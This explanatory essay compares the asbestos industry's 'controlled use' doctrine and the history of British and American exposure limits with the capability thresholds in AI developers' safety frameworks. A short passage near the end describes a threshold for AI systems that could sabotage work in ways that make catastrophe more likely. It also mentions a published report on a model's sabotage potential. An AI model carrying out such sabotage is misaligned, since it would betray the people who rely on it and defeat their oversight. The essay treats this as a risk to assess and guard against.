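# Asbestos "controlled use" and AI capability thresholds compared

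## Background: asbestos, controlled use and AI capability thresholds

Controlled use is the doctrine that companies may continue to mine, sell and use asbestos as long as people's exposure to its dust stays below a set limit. The asbestos industry defended the doctrine for decades, sometimes calling it "safe use" or "responsible use", and mining and export continued on that basis. Since 2023, several artificial intelligence (AI) developers have adopted policies that set limits for their own products. These policies define levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Both arrangements let producers continue under certain conditions, which can raise the suspicion that the conditions exist mainly to keep production going.

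### Asbestos and its diseases

"Asbestos" is more a trade name than a scientific one. Virta (2006), in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) circular, uses it for the fibrous varieties of six natural minerals that have gone into commercial products. The fibres are strong and flexible, resist heat, chemicals and electricity, and can be woven. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, made up over 90% of the asbestos used in the twentieth century. The other five minerals are amphiboles, of which crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown) mattered most commercially. Chrysotile is the only type that has sold in any quantity since 2000, so present-day defences of controlled use are in practice defences of white asbestos.

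Most of the fibre went into buildings. The Hatschek machine of 1907 mass-produced asbestos-cement sheets, a 1929 process did the same for pipes, and the young car industry needed asbestos for brakes and clutches. By 1958 asbestos had about 3,000 applications. In Virta's breakdown of the American market from 1965 to 2003, flooring accounted for 21%, cement pipe for 18%, roofing for 12% and friction products such as brakes for 11%. These uses matter for controlling exposure because much of the fibre left the factory in products that builders and mechanics would later cut, drill or tear out.

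Breathing asbestos fibres causes three main diseases. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, was the first that doctors recognised, and its frequency is closely related to exposure. Two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, reported in 1930 on their examination of 363 asbestos workers. They found asbestosis in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job and in none of those with less than four. Gee and Greenberg, in their European Environment Agency chapter *Asbestos*, think the overall rate of 25% was probably too low, because the inspectors saw only current workers and missed those who had left through ill health.

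The link between asbestos and lung cancer took longer to establish. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of an asbestos factory in Rochdale, in the north of England, where workers with 20 years or more of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress the findings. Gee and Greenberg cite figures from 1979 in which asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

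Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is normally very rare and usually kills within a year. In 1960 the pathologist J.C. Wagner and his colleagues reported 47 cases from the asbestos mining areas of South Africa and found earlier exposure in all but two. Many of these patients had been exposed to the dust outside work, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma, whereas asbestosis and most lung cancers seem to need ten years or more.

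The cancers also take decades to appear. Lung cancer appears some 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma after about 40 on average. One London surgeon who died of mesothelioma at 47 had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under his hospital while he was a student and trainee there, at some point between 1966 and 1973. A 1999 projection put the peak of Britain's mesothelioma deaths 50 to 60 years after the peak of its asbestos imports.

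This delay also makes it hard to tell whether a factory has become safer. Suppose a factory halves its dust. For the next 20 years, the cancers among its staff come from the old conditions, and the good health of newer workers proves very little because their cancers are not yet due. By the time they are due, the factory has changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna" and suspect it in a 1964 paper on the same Rochdale factory, which suggested that the danger to life in the regulated areas might have been eliminated. Nobody can properly check an exposure limit against cancer deaths until decades after it comes into force.

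By 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), had concluded that white, blue and brown asbestos all cause cancer and that it knew of no safe level of exposure to any of them. Scientists continued to debate how much less carcinogenic white asbestos is than the other two. The agency's conclusion about exposure is consistent with less dust meaning less risk, since it means only that nobody has found a dose at which the risk is zero.

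### How much, and when

World asbestos output peaked in 1977 at just under 4.8 million tonnes. The current USGS data sheet, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), estimates 2025 output at 960,000 tonnes, a fifth of the peak: 310,000 from Russia, 250,000 each from China and Kazakhstan, and 150,000 from Brazil. The Russian figure may be too low. *A Peek behind Russia’s Asbestos Curtain* (2026), from the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (IBAS), quotes an assessment, based on newer data, that Russian mines are "producing at typical levels" after all. IBAS campaigns for a worldwide ban and had hoped they were not.

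The historian McCulloch (2006) wrote in *Saving the Asbestos Industry, 1960 to 2006* that more than half of all the asbestos used in the twentieth century went into use after 1975, 45 years after Merewether and Price and 20 after Doll. McCulloch has done some consulting for lawyers who represent asbestos plaintiffs, as the journal disclosed, but Virta's yearly production table also supports the claim. It adds up to about 90.7 million tonnes for 1976 to 2000, or 52% of the century's 174.6 million. Production matches consumption only if nobody stockpiled fibre on a large scale, which Virta also assumes.

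After the 1970s, asbestos use shifted towards poorer countries. *National Use of Asbestos in Relation to Economic Development* (Le, Takahashi and colleagues, 2009) compares asbestos use with national income in 135 countries from 1920 to 2003. Annual use per person peaked at 2.95 kg in high-income countries in 1970; at 0.82 kg in middle-income countries in 1997; and at 0.19 kg in low-income countries in 2000. By 2003, middle-income countries were using about seven times as much per person as high-income countries. By then or soon afterwards, the WHO and the International Labour Organization had advised countries to stop using asbestos altogether. Le and colleagues suggest that the long delay before illness falsely reassures newer users.

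### The doctrine of controlled use

In its simplest form the doctrine runs like this: the harm depends on the dose, people can control the dose, so production may continue.

Dose here means the amount of fibre a person breathes in. An exposure limit is the highest concentration of airborne asbestos a standard allows at work. Since the late 1960s the usual unit has been fibres per millilitre of air (f/ml), or equivalently fibres per cubic centimetre. Because the damage builds up over a working life, researchers multiply the concentration by the years of work to get fibre-years. Ten years at 2 f/ml and twenty years at 1 f/ml both come to 20 fibre-years.

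The best-supported part of the argument for controlled use is that the harm depends on the dose, and Merewether and Price's figures support this for asbestosis. But a limit that prevents asbestosis may not prevent cancer, and the first British limit measured in fibres, set in 1969, did not take cancer into account.

The claim that people can control the dose is much harder to defend, because it has to hold for everyone who handles the material, not only the staff of a well-run mill. In 1964 the American physician Irving Selikoff studied insulation workers, who install asbestos but do not make it. He used trade union records because he had been refused access to company records. Of 392 men with 20 or more years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis.

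The conclusion that production may continue depends on a judgment that the remaining risk is worth taking, which even a perfect measurement of that risk would not settle. It matters whether the person who makes that judgment also sells asbestos.

### Frontier models, safety frameworks and thresholds

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Developers have made models more capable largely by scaling, which means training larger models with more computing power and data. They cannot predict exactly which abilities a new model will have, so they test for them during and after training. Some of these abilities are dangerous. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help repair it or break into it, and a model that knows a great deal of biology might help someone make a weapon.

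A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links such abilities to safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both date from 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in 2025. Many of these followed a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies.

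A capability threshold in such a policy describes a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. For example, a model might reach a threshold if it could give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to build a biological weapon. The developer writes the description and, for the most part, runs the tests to determine whether a model fits it. The safeguards may include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), monitoring of user activity, filters that block dangerous requests, and restrictions on access. Some frameworks also contain a stop rule, a written requirement to stop training or release under stated conditions, typically when the safeguards are not ready.

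A capability threshold together with its safeguards is a closer counterpart to the asbestos exposure limit than the threshold alone, because together they set the conditions under which the dangerous thing may stay in production. An employer is in breach when the air exceeds an exposure limit, whereas a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold has broken no rule but must provide more protection than before. An exposure limit is also a number, so two inspectors with the same equipment can compare their readings, while a capability threshold is usually a description in words, and whether a model fits it is partly a matter of judgement.

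Unlike asbestos disease, most of the harms the frameworks address would be sudden, such as a crippling cyberattack or a deliberate epidemic, so the evidence would not take 40 years to appear. But the developer has to set its threshold before any such harm has happened, with no equivalent of the 363 asbestos workers to examine.

### The licensing charge and the reply to it

The licensing charge is the claim that a limit set by the producer serves mainly to make continued expansion acceptable. In the case of asbestos, the charge is that the exposure limit shifted the debate from whether to sell the fibre to how much dust to allow. Similarly, for AI, the charge is that a framework shifts the debate from whether anyone should build a more dangerous model to which safeguards should come with it.

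One reply is that AI thresholds differ from controlled use because they can force a halt. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. If that promise is real, a threshold can stop a model as well as permit it.

The disagreement is mostly about facts. A stop rule that never stops anything doesn't answer the charge. A halt doesn't answer it either if an accident, a lawsuit or a government order caused it and it would have happened without any threshold. Developers halted some training and held back some releases in 2026, and the strength of the reply depends on what part the thresholds played.

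### Earlier comparisons of AI with asbestos

Several writers have already compared AI to asbestos, usually with the cost of removal in mind. In *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), published on his site Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos we're shoveling into the walls of our high-tech society". His complaint is that companies have to maintain their code, and AI produces vastly more of it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports a broader comparison by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who says that AI and asbestos are both extremely useful, sit unseen in everything, and would be very hard to clean up if a problem came to light.

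*AI and Asbestos*, a 2024 post by the web developer Bjarnason, comes closer to controlled use because it compares the arguments for continuing to use asbestos and AI. Bjarnason takes a typical remark about AI tools, that a few uses "have real potential", and swaps in the word "asbestos". He writes that industry campaigns against asbestos bans also stressed benefits such as cheaper car parts and cheaper water purification. However, he is criticising the habit of trading harms against benefits, and he does not discuss any limits.

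*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay about toxic chemicals and radiation, mainly discusses limits. Regulators in those fields have long had to choose between two assumptions about low doses. The threshold assumption is that exposure below a certain level is essentially harmless, while the linear no-threshold assumption is that every dose, however small, adds a proportionate risk. The choice can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude, and the essay concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". It makes a similar point about AI. When a developer argues that a model is fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how far the choice of test had already determined that conclusion. The essay acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses, including that small changes to a model can alter how safe it is, while the physics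 of radiation does not change. It does not discuss the developers' own frameworks.

No published work seems to compare controlled use with scaling policies such as Anthropic's, although a short post or talk would be easy to miss.

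## How asbestos exposure limits were set

The first British rules on asbestos dust, made in 1931, set no numerical limit. Nobody was counting asbestos fibres in factory air at the time, so the rules used one job in the asbestos mills as a benchmark and required employers to act wherever the dust was worse. Numerical limits came later, first in the United States and then in Britain, and for some years each country used a limit produced by the other.

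### The spinning room as a benchmark, 1930 to 1931

The benchmark came from Merewether and Price's inquiry. Merewether, a doctor in the Factory Inspectorate, wrote the medical half of their report, and Price, an engineer, wrote the half on suppressing dust. Bartrip's *Too little, too late?* (1998) uses government, company and trade union papers to reconstruct how their findings became law. Merewether could not determine how much asbestosis each process caused, but he noticed that spinners had very little of it. He reasoned that if employers reduced dust below the level those spinners had worked in, the disease would not develop fully within an average working life. He expected its "almost total disappearance" as methods of suppressing dust improved.

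In July 1930 six inspectors met seven representatives of asbestos firms. They left the details to a sub-committee of two inspectors and three industry men. Firms with a seat on the sub-committee also ran the ventilation experiments. By January 1931 the sub-committee had settled on a standard it called the "dust datum". This was based on the conditions of flyer spinning, one of the less dusty ways of making asbestos yarn, without exhaust ventilation but "under good general conditions". Any dustier process needed preventive measures.

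Merewether had asked for less dust than his spinners had breathed, while the sub-committee accepted as much as a well-kept spinning room gave off. The two levels may have been similar, because a good spinning room in 1930 may well have been cleaner than the ones where his cases had worked, but nobody could tell without measurements.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, saw the proposals only after the manufacturers had agreed to them. Its delegates asked the inspectors to make exhaust ventilation compulsory in ship reconditioning and to include flyer spinning in the rules. The inspectors refused both but agreed to smaller requests, such as impermeable sacks and overalls. The regulations took effect in March 1932. They exempted occasional exposure and work on board ships, so they did not cover many asbestos installers. They also did not address cancer, but the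 first reports of lung cancer in people with asbestosis appeared only in the mid-1930s.

Historians disagree about the manufacturers' motives in those meetings. The legal scholar Nick Wikeley, whose 1992 article on the regulations has "a licence to kill" in its title, argued that they co-operated to protect their interests and conceded only the minimum. Bartrip finds no evidence that they were reluctant. The law gave employers a right to object to new rules, so the Home Office, the ministry in charge, had to bargain with them. The manufacturers won only a few changes, one of which let young people already in the dustiest jobs stay there. Thomas Legge, the TUC's medical adviser, praised the outcome. He was not easily satisfied, having resigned from the Inspectorate because the government would not ban lead in paint. But he also believed that asbestos had no suitable substitute.

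Bartrip makes a good case that everyone involved sincerely thought less dust would solve the problem, but his evidence that it did is weaker. He notes that there were 18 asbestosis deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while asbestos imports were more than 600% higher, and concludes that the industry had become safer for its size. But the people who died in 1957 had breathed most of their dust in earlier decades, when Britain was importing much less. Comparing their deaths with 1957 imports makes the regulations look more effective than they were.

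### Five million particles per cubic foot

American researchers produced the first numerical limit. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (Lemen and Landrigan, 2017) begins its account of that limit with a 1935 study of textile workers, in which 87% of those with more than 15 years in the industry had changes on their lung X-rays. The researchers who conducted the study thought that engineers could cut the dust by as much as 75%, that going further would cost too much, and that it was "not practicable as yet" to set a standard.

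Three years later, the US Public Health Service still proposed a limit of 5 million particles per cubic foot of air, averaged over time. Its researchers had measured the dust in asbestos textile plants and compared it with the workers' medical findings. They wrote that new cases of asbestosis would not appear below this limit.

The data could not support that. Three workers had asbestosis despite working only in lower concentrations. Only 66 of the workers, or 12%, had spent more than ten years in the job, and most had spent fewer than five, so many who would later fall ill still looked healthy. The researchers knew this and called their figure tentative, to stand "until better data are available". A wartime study of American naval shipyards repeated the mistake. It found three cases of asbestosis among pipe coverers, all in men exposed above the limit, and concluded that the work was safe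 below that level, although the great majority of the men had fewer than five years' exposure.

The tentative figure lasted thirty years. By 1942 several American states had written it into law, and in 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, which despite its name is not a government body, adopted it as a threshold limit value (TLV). A TLV is the concentration that the Conference judges nearly all workers can be exposed to day after day without harm. Herbert Stokinger, a member of the committee that sets these values, told the 1956 annual meeting that they were "nothing but educated guesses". For substances that cause cancer, he suggested making the limit 100 to 500 times stricter. He later chaired the committee for 15 years and, according to Lemen and Landrigan, disregarded the evidence that asbestos causes cancer.

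Britain used the American figure too. In 1982 a minister gave Parliament a list of past limits, recorded in Hansard (1982), the official report of its debates. Before 1969, he said, the Factory Inspectorate had published the American TLV as guidance, and for asbestos this was 177 particles per cubic centimetre. That is the 1938 number in metric units:

- One cubic foot is 30.48 × 30.48 × 30.48 = 28,317 cubic centimetres.
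- 5,000,000 particles ÷ 28,317 = 176.6, or 177 particles per cubic centimetre.

British inspectors were therefore also relying on a study in which most of the workers had fewer than five years in the job.

A particle count includes every kind of dust, and the minister told Parliament that nobody could convert it into a fibre count. The Americans made a rough conversion in 1968, when they lowered the TLV to 2 million particles per cubic foot and treated this as equal to 12 f/ml. At the same rate, the old limit would have been about 30 f/ml. Stokinger's safety factors would have cut that to between 0.06 and 0.3 f/ml, roughly the level American law set in the 1990s.

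### Richard Doll and the Rochdale workforce

The next limit was based on evidence from a single factory in Rochdale, run by Turner Brothers Asbestos. The factory was also the headquarters of Turner & Newall, the largest asbestos company in Britain. *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology* (Tweedale, 2007) traces three decades of research there using the company's archive, which was disclosed in American lawsuits in the 1990s.

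In 1953 the company asked Richard Doll to study lung cancer among its workers. He found a tenfold risk and published it in 1955 against the company's wishes. In revising his drafts, which are in the archive, he added the suggestion that the 1931 dust regulations had eliminated the lung cancer hazard at the factory. Some historians think he made these changes under pressure from the company, a view Tweedale reports without claiming to prove.

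The suggestion that lung cancer was a relic of the old conditions was valuable to Turner & Newall, whatever its origin, because it let the company acknowledge Doll's finding and carry on. The follow-up of the mid-1960s strengthened this impression. It suggested that the danger to life might be over but cautioned that nobody could yet say so with confidence, and the company favoured the suggestion over the caveat.

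The follow-up was weak evidence for either half. By 1961 only 198 men had worked in the factory for 20 years or more, and the researchers had not traced everyone. In 1971 a Turner & Newall doctor, Hilton Lewinsohn, told Irving Selikoff about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the published studies did not include. An earlier company doctor, Bill Kerns, was appalled by the dust and resigned in 1965 after the company refused to let him publish cases of mesothelioma.

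### Two fibres per millilitre

In 1968 the British Occupational Hygiene Society (BOHS) proposed a limit of 2 f/ml for white asbestos. Tweedale describes the BOHS as an unofficial, self-appointed body made up mostly of industry doctors and scientists. It worked from the Rochdale data, so a company that would have to meet the limit had also supplied the evidence for it. The BOHS expected its limit to cut the risk of asbestosis to about 1% over a working life. It did not estimate the risk of cancer.

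A worker exposed to 2 f/ml over a 50-year working life accumulates 2 × 50 = 100 fibre-years of exposure. A person doing physical work breathes roughly 10 cubic metres (10 million millilitres) of air in a shift, so at 2 f/ml they inhale about 20 million fibres a day, counting only those visible under an optical microscope.

The limit was still strict compared with the old guidance, at about one-fifteenth of the earlier level on the rough American conversion. The government adopted it almost at once as the ceiling for white and brown asbestos in its guidance on the Asbestos Regulations 1969, and set 0.2 f/ml for blue. Inspectors applied the ceiling as a four-hour average and allowed up to 12 f/ml over any ten minutes, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1979). Four ten-minute periods at 12 f/ml, with clean air for the rest of the four hours, would average exactly 2 f/ml.

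Julian Peto, a statistician who joined Doll's unit at Oxford in 1974, went back to Rochdale and tried to relate disease to dust. He and Doll soon found excess lung cancer among people who had started work after 1933, so the new conditions were causing cancer as well. In an analysis published in the *Lancet* in March 1978, Peto assumed that deaths from each asbestos disease rise in proportion to the dust. Under certain further assumptions, he calculated that about 10% of male asbestos workers might eventually die of an asbestos disease after 50 years at 2 f/ml. He warned that the figure was based on small numbers from one factory.

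Comparing Peto's 10% with the committee's 1% exaggerates the committee's error, because the two figures measure different things. The committee estimated how many workers would develop asbestosis, while Peto estimated how many would die of any asbestos disease, including the cancers that the committee had left out. Gee and Greenberg report instead that Peto told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at the limit. The limit was far from safe on either account, but on theirs the committee was about ten times too optimistic even about the one disease it had considered.

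Peto criticised the BOHS standard only mildly in print. He and Doll had agreed to publish nothing without Turner Brothers' approval. When Peto sent the company his draft, its managers never openly threatened to block it, but they repeatedly asked for changes. They wanted him to cut a passage on how white asbestos fibres travel to the lining of the lung, or at least to present the idea as speculation. He kept the passage but gave way on other points. In a private letter, which a government committee saw in 1983, he called the standard "wildly wrong", and he later regretted having criticised it "far too obliquely" in print. He also sat briefly on the BOHS's asbestos sub-committee, where, by Tweedale's account, his objections disrupted plans for another limit that would have suited the industry.

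The managers also argued with Peto about how dusty the factory had been. Statisticians estimate the danger of each fibre by comparing the amount of disease with the amount of dust, so the more dust the workers had breathed, the less dangerous each fibre would seem and the safer 2 f/ml would appear. The company believed that some jobs had averaged as much as 26 f/ml as late as 1972. Peto thought that averages had never exceeded 15 f/ml after 1931. A 1968 paper on the same factory, one of the papers the company planned to use as proof that cancer was a thing of the past, had recorded nothing above 8 f/ml. Reliable measurements did not exist before the 1960s, so nobody could say who was right about the years when workers had breathed the dust that caused most of the deaths.

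### What a linear formula gives

The usual way to estimate lung cancer risk from asbestos is a straight line:

relative risk = 1 + K × concentration × years

The relative risk is a worker's risk of lung cancer divided by that of a similar person with no exposure. K is the extra risk that each fibre-year adds. Later estimates from Rochdale put K at roughly 0.01, which means that 100 fibre-years roughly double the risk. For 50 years of work at two different limits:

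- At 2 f/ml, the relative risk is 1 + 0.01 × 2 × 50 = 2.
- At 0.1 f/ml, it is 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 50 = 1.05.

Suppose a man has a 5% chance of dying of lung cancer without asbestos exposure. Fifty years of exposure at 2 f/ml would raise it to 10%, which is 50 extra deaths in every 1,000 such men. Fifty years at 0.1 f/ml would raise it to 5.25%, or two to three extra deaths per 1,000. Cutting the limit twentyfold therefore cuts the extra deaths twentyfold but does not eliminate them. The formula does not include deaths from mesothelioma.

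The straight line is an assumption. Peto thought it was biologically plausible for cancer and worth accepting provisionally, because he did not expect accurate data on exposures below 2 f/ml for the foreseeable future. But he thought a safe threshold might exist for deaths from asbestosis.

### Why the limit of 1968 left out cancer

Doll had published his finding 13 years before the BOHS set its limit, so the committee could not claim to be unaware of it. Turner & Newall's attempt to suppress the study failed, so it does not explain the omission either. The omission is easier to explain by what many people had come to believe about cancer in the meantime.

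One belief was that the problem was already over. Bartrip quotes Doll's 1955 conclusion that asbestosis and the lung cancer that went with it had become "progressively less" common as workers had spent fewer years in pre-1933 conditions. A committee that accepted this would see no need for a cancer limit. A second belief, also in Doll's wording, was that lung cancer in asbestos workers went along with asbestosis. If so, a limit that prevented asbestosis would also deal with the cancer. British compensation rules followed the same idea for decades. The government began to compensate asbestos-related lung cancer only some 30 years after Doll's paper, and then only in people who also had asbestosis.

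Because of the latency lacuna, the Rochdale data could not have corrected either belief by 1968.

Doll told Tweedale in 1998 that in the 1950s and 1960s "no one thought" the cancer risk was likely to be proportional to dose down to trivial levels, but the record does not fully support him. Stokinger had proposed his much stricter limits for carcinogens in 1956. Doll himself chaired inquiries for the British health ministry in 1968 and 1971, which concluded that asbestos posed a cancer risk to the public and that "no amount of exposure is completely free from risk". The ministry withheld both reports until public pressure forced their release in 1975. Throughout the seven years after the first report, the limit for British workers took no account of cancer.

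The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) also left out cancer when it recommended a limit of 2 f/ml in 1972, but it did so openly. According to its *Revised Recommended Asbestos Standard* (1976), NIOSH had believed the limit would prevent asbestosis and recognised that it would not prevent cancer.

Cancer also makes it harder to set a limit that lets the industry keep running. For asbestosis, a committee could hope to find a level that harmed almost nobody. But if every dose of asbestos adds some cancer, any limit above zero allows some deaths, and somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. Peto told Turner Brothers in 1979 that he had always thought risks "of the order of 1% or 2%" quite acceptable, and he made clear that this was a personal judgement. The trade unions saw such figures as a way of justifying what industry wanted to do anyway. If 2 f/ml meant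 a 10% risk, the risk was well above what Peto considered acceptable, and a proportional reduction to 1% would have required a limit of about 0.2 f/ml.

### How the limits fell

Britain's next cut followed a scandal over conditions at an asbestos factory in Hebden Bridge, Yorkshire, which forced the government to appoint the Advisory Committee on Asbestos in 1976. In an interim statement, the committee left the 2 f/ml limit in place and added a general duty to reduce exposure as far as was reasonably practicable. Its final report, in 1979, recommended limits of 1 f/ml for white asbestos and 0.5 f/ml for brown. It also recommended banning blue asbestos and sprayed insulation, although the industry had already given up blue asbestos and largely given up sprayed insulation.

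The government then did not act on the recommendations for nearly three years. In July 1982 a television documentary showed Alice Jefferson, who had worked at the Hebden Bridge factory for a few months, dying of mesothelioma. Within days, according to Tweedale, the government acted on the report. The new limits applied from January 1983, and the Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos control limits and measurement of airborne dust concentrations* (1983) credits them to the advisory committee. In 1984 the government halved the limit for white asbestos again, to 0.5 f/ml.

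American limits fell faster at first. The new regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), adopted the 1968 TLV of 12 f/ml as its first limit in May 1971. A trade union federation used Selikoff's data to petition for a lower limit, and in December OSHA issued an emergency limit of 5 f/ml. In February 1972, NIOSH recommended 2 f/ml and proposed giving employers two years to comply, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. OSHA gave them four years, keeping the limit at 5 f/ml until July 1976. From then on, the American limit matched the British one.

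In 1979 OSHA and NIOSH set up a joint committee. In its report, the committee called the 2 f/ml limit "grossly inadequate", partly because the BOHS had designed it only to minimise asbestosis.

In 1975 OSHA proposed lowering its limit to 0.5 f/ml, but it dropped the plan after the industry lobbied against it and six members of Congress called it economically infeasible. In 1976 NIOSH recommended 0.1, the lowest level that generally available microscopes could reliably measure, and said that only a ban could assure protection against cancer. OSHA lowered its limit to 0.2 ten years later, in 1986, and to 0.1 in 1994.

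The table applies the Rochdale formula to each of these limits, assuming a K of 0.01 and 50 years of work. Studies of other workforces have produced different values of K, so the last column is better for comparing the limits than for estimating the exact risk at each one. The British figures are for white asbestos.

| Limit (f/ml) | Where and when | Fibre-years in 50 years | Relative risk of lung cancer |
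|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | US, May 1971 | 600 | 7 |
| 5 | US, December 1971 | 250 | 3.5 |
| 2 | UK, 1969; US, 1976 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | UK, 1983 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | UK, 1984 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | US, 1986 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | US, 1994 | 5 | 1.05 |

The later American limits took cancer into account because the courts had required OSHA to estimate the risk. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA had to show a significant risk before it could set a permanent standard. After that, the agency published estimates of the deaths that a new limit would prevent. When it adopted 0.2 f/ml in 1986, OSHA stated that workers would still be at significant risk at that limit, but that a lower one was not feasible. An appeals court then asked why 0.1 f/ml was infeasible when some workplaces were already below it.

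### Capture or good faith

Greenberg (2004), in *The British approach to asbestos standard setting*, compares a century of published British standards with industry and government archives. He concludes that each standard Britain accepted matched what was technically and economically practicable for production. Much of the history fits this conclusion. The 1931 dust datum was based on conditions in an existing job, and the 1979 inquiry banned what the industry had mostly abandoned. American practice was similar, except that OSHA said outright in 1986 that it had chosen its limit based on feasibility.

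Tweedale argues that the trouble began earlier, with the choice of whom to study. Turner & Newall supplied the data, had a right of approval over publication and asked for changes to drafts. The research focused on workers in its factory, where dust was easiest to control, and hardly covered insulators and builders, a much larger group. He adds that the company gave £50,000 to Green College, the Oxford college that Doll headed. Doll testified that the gift had nothing to do with him. Tweedale still credits the Rochdale research with helping to reduce the dust and the risk in the factory, and he thinks Peto did a real service by discrediting the BOHS limit.

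Bartrip's defence of the regulators and manufacturers applies to 1931 but not to 1968. In 1931 the inspectors knew of one disease and had reason to hope that better ventilation would end it. By 1968 the company had known of Doll's cancer finding for 13 years and had refused to let its doctor publish cases of mesothelioma.

Even for 1931, evidence that people were sincere does not settle whether the industry shaped the rules. The law required the Home Office to negotiate with employers and to ask only for what was reasonably practicable, and the manufacturers had the factories and the engineers. Under those conditions, honest people would still have set a limit the industry could accept. The TUC's delegates seem to have understood this. One of them, Will Sherwood, wrote in July 1931 that he would have liked one or two further amendments, but "I believe we have got as far as we can get".

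## How AI developers set their capability thresholds

AI developers write their own capability thresholds and can revise them without asking a ministry, whereas the asbestos manufacturers had to negotiate with one. New laws in California and the European Union affect how developers document their safety practices, but when OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for those laws in May 2026, it said its own Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, and all three companies set their thresholds in much the same way.

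### From a scenario of harm to a decision

A developer starts with a scenario of harm. Suppose a person with an undergraduate science degree wants to release a dangerous virus and has an AI model to help. The developer works out which steps would stop that person today and what abilities a model would need to get them past those steps. A description of those abilities becomes the capability threshold. The developer then builds tests for them, called evaluations, and runs them on new models. People at the company use the results to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and the company decides whether to continue as before or add safeguards first.

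Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI think it is extremely difficult to map every route from a general-purpose technology to serious harm, so they expect developers to begin with a few key scenarios (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). A harm outside those scenarios therefore has no threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI narrows the range of risks further by counting an ability as relevant only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people can already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

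Tests can miss some of a model's abilities. In its public update log, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. A dust sample taken while half of a factory's machines were idle could similarly underestimate asbestos exposure.

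A few senior people make the judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final determination. They pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic needs those two bodies' approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI relies largely on internal research and adds feedback from academics, industry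 bodies and governments "where appropriate".

Two judgements from 2026 show how uncertain it can be whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It voluntarily published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which did much of what the threshold would have required. In August, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the highest level of cyberattack ability in its model Astra, and it treated this doubt as a reason to act.

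### The main definitions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls these two CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts now needed to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates. With the model, that team could design and spread an agent about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. If the team had only the best AI models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to do this. Since this baseline is fixed, Anthropic can't argue that a new model adds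 little because rival models already offer the same help.

Another threshold concerns sabotage by the AI system itself. A system reaches this threshold if people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A company can therefore cross the threshold by relying more on an existing model or giving it more access.

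The threshold for automated research applies to AI research for now. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. To count as dramatic acceleration, progress must be double the rate Anthropic would expect and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling.

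Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and triples the efficiency with which developers use it:

- A normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9.
- A year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

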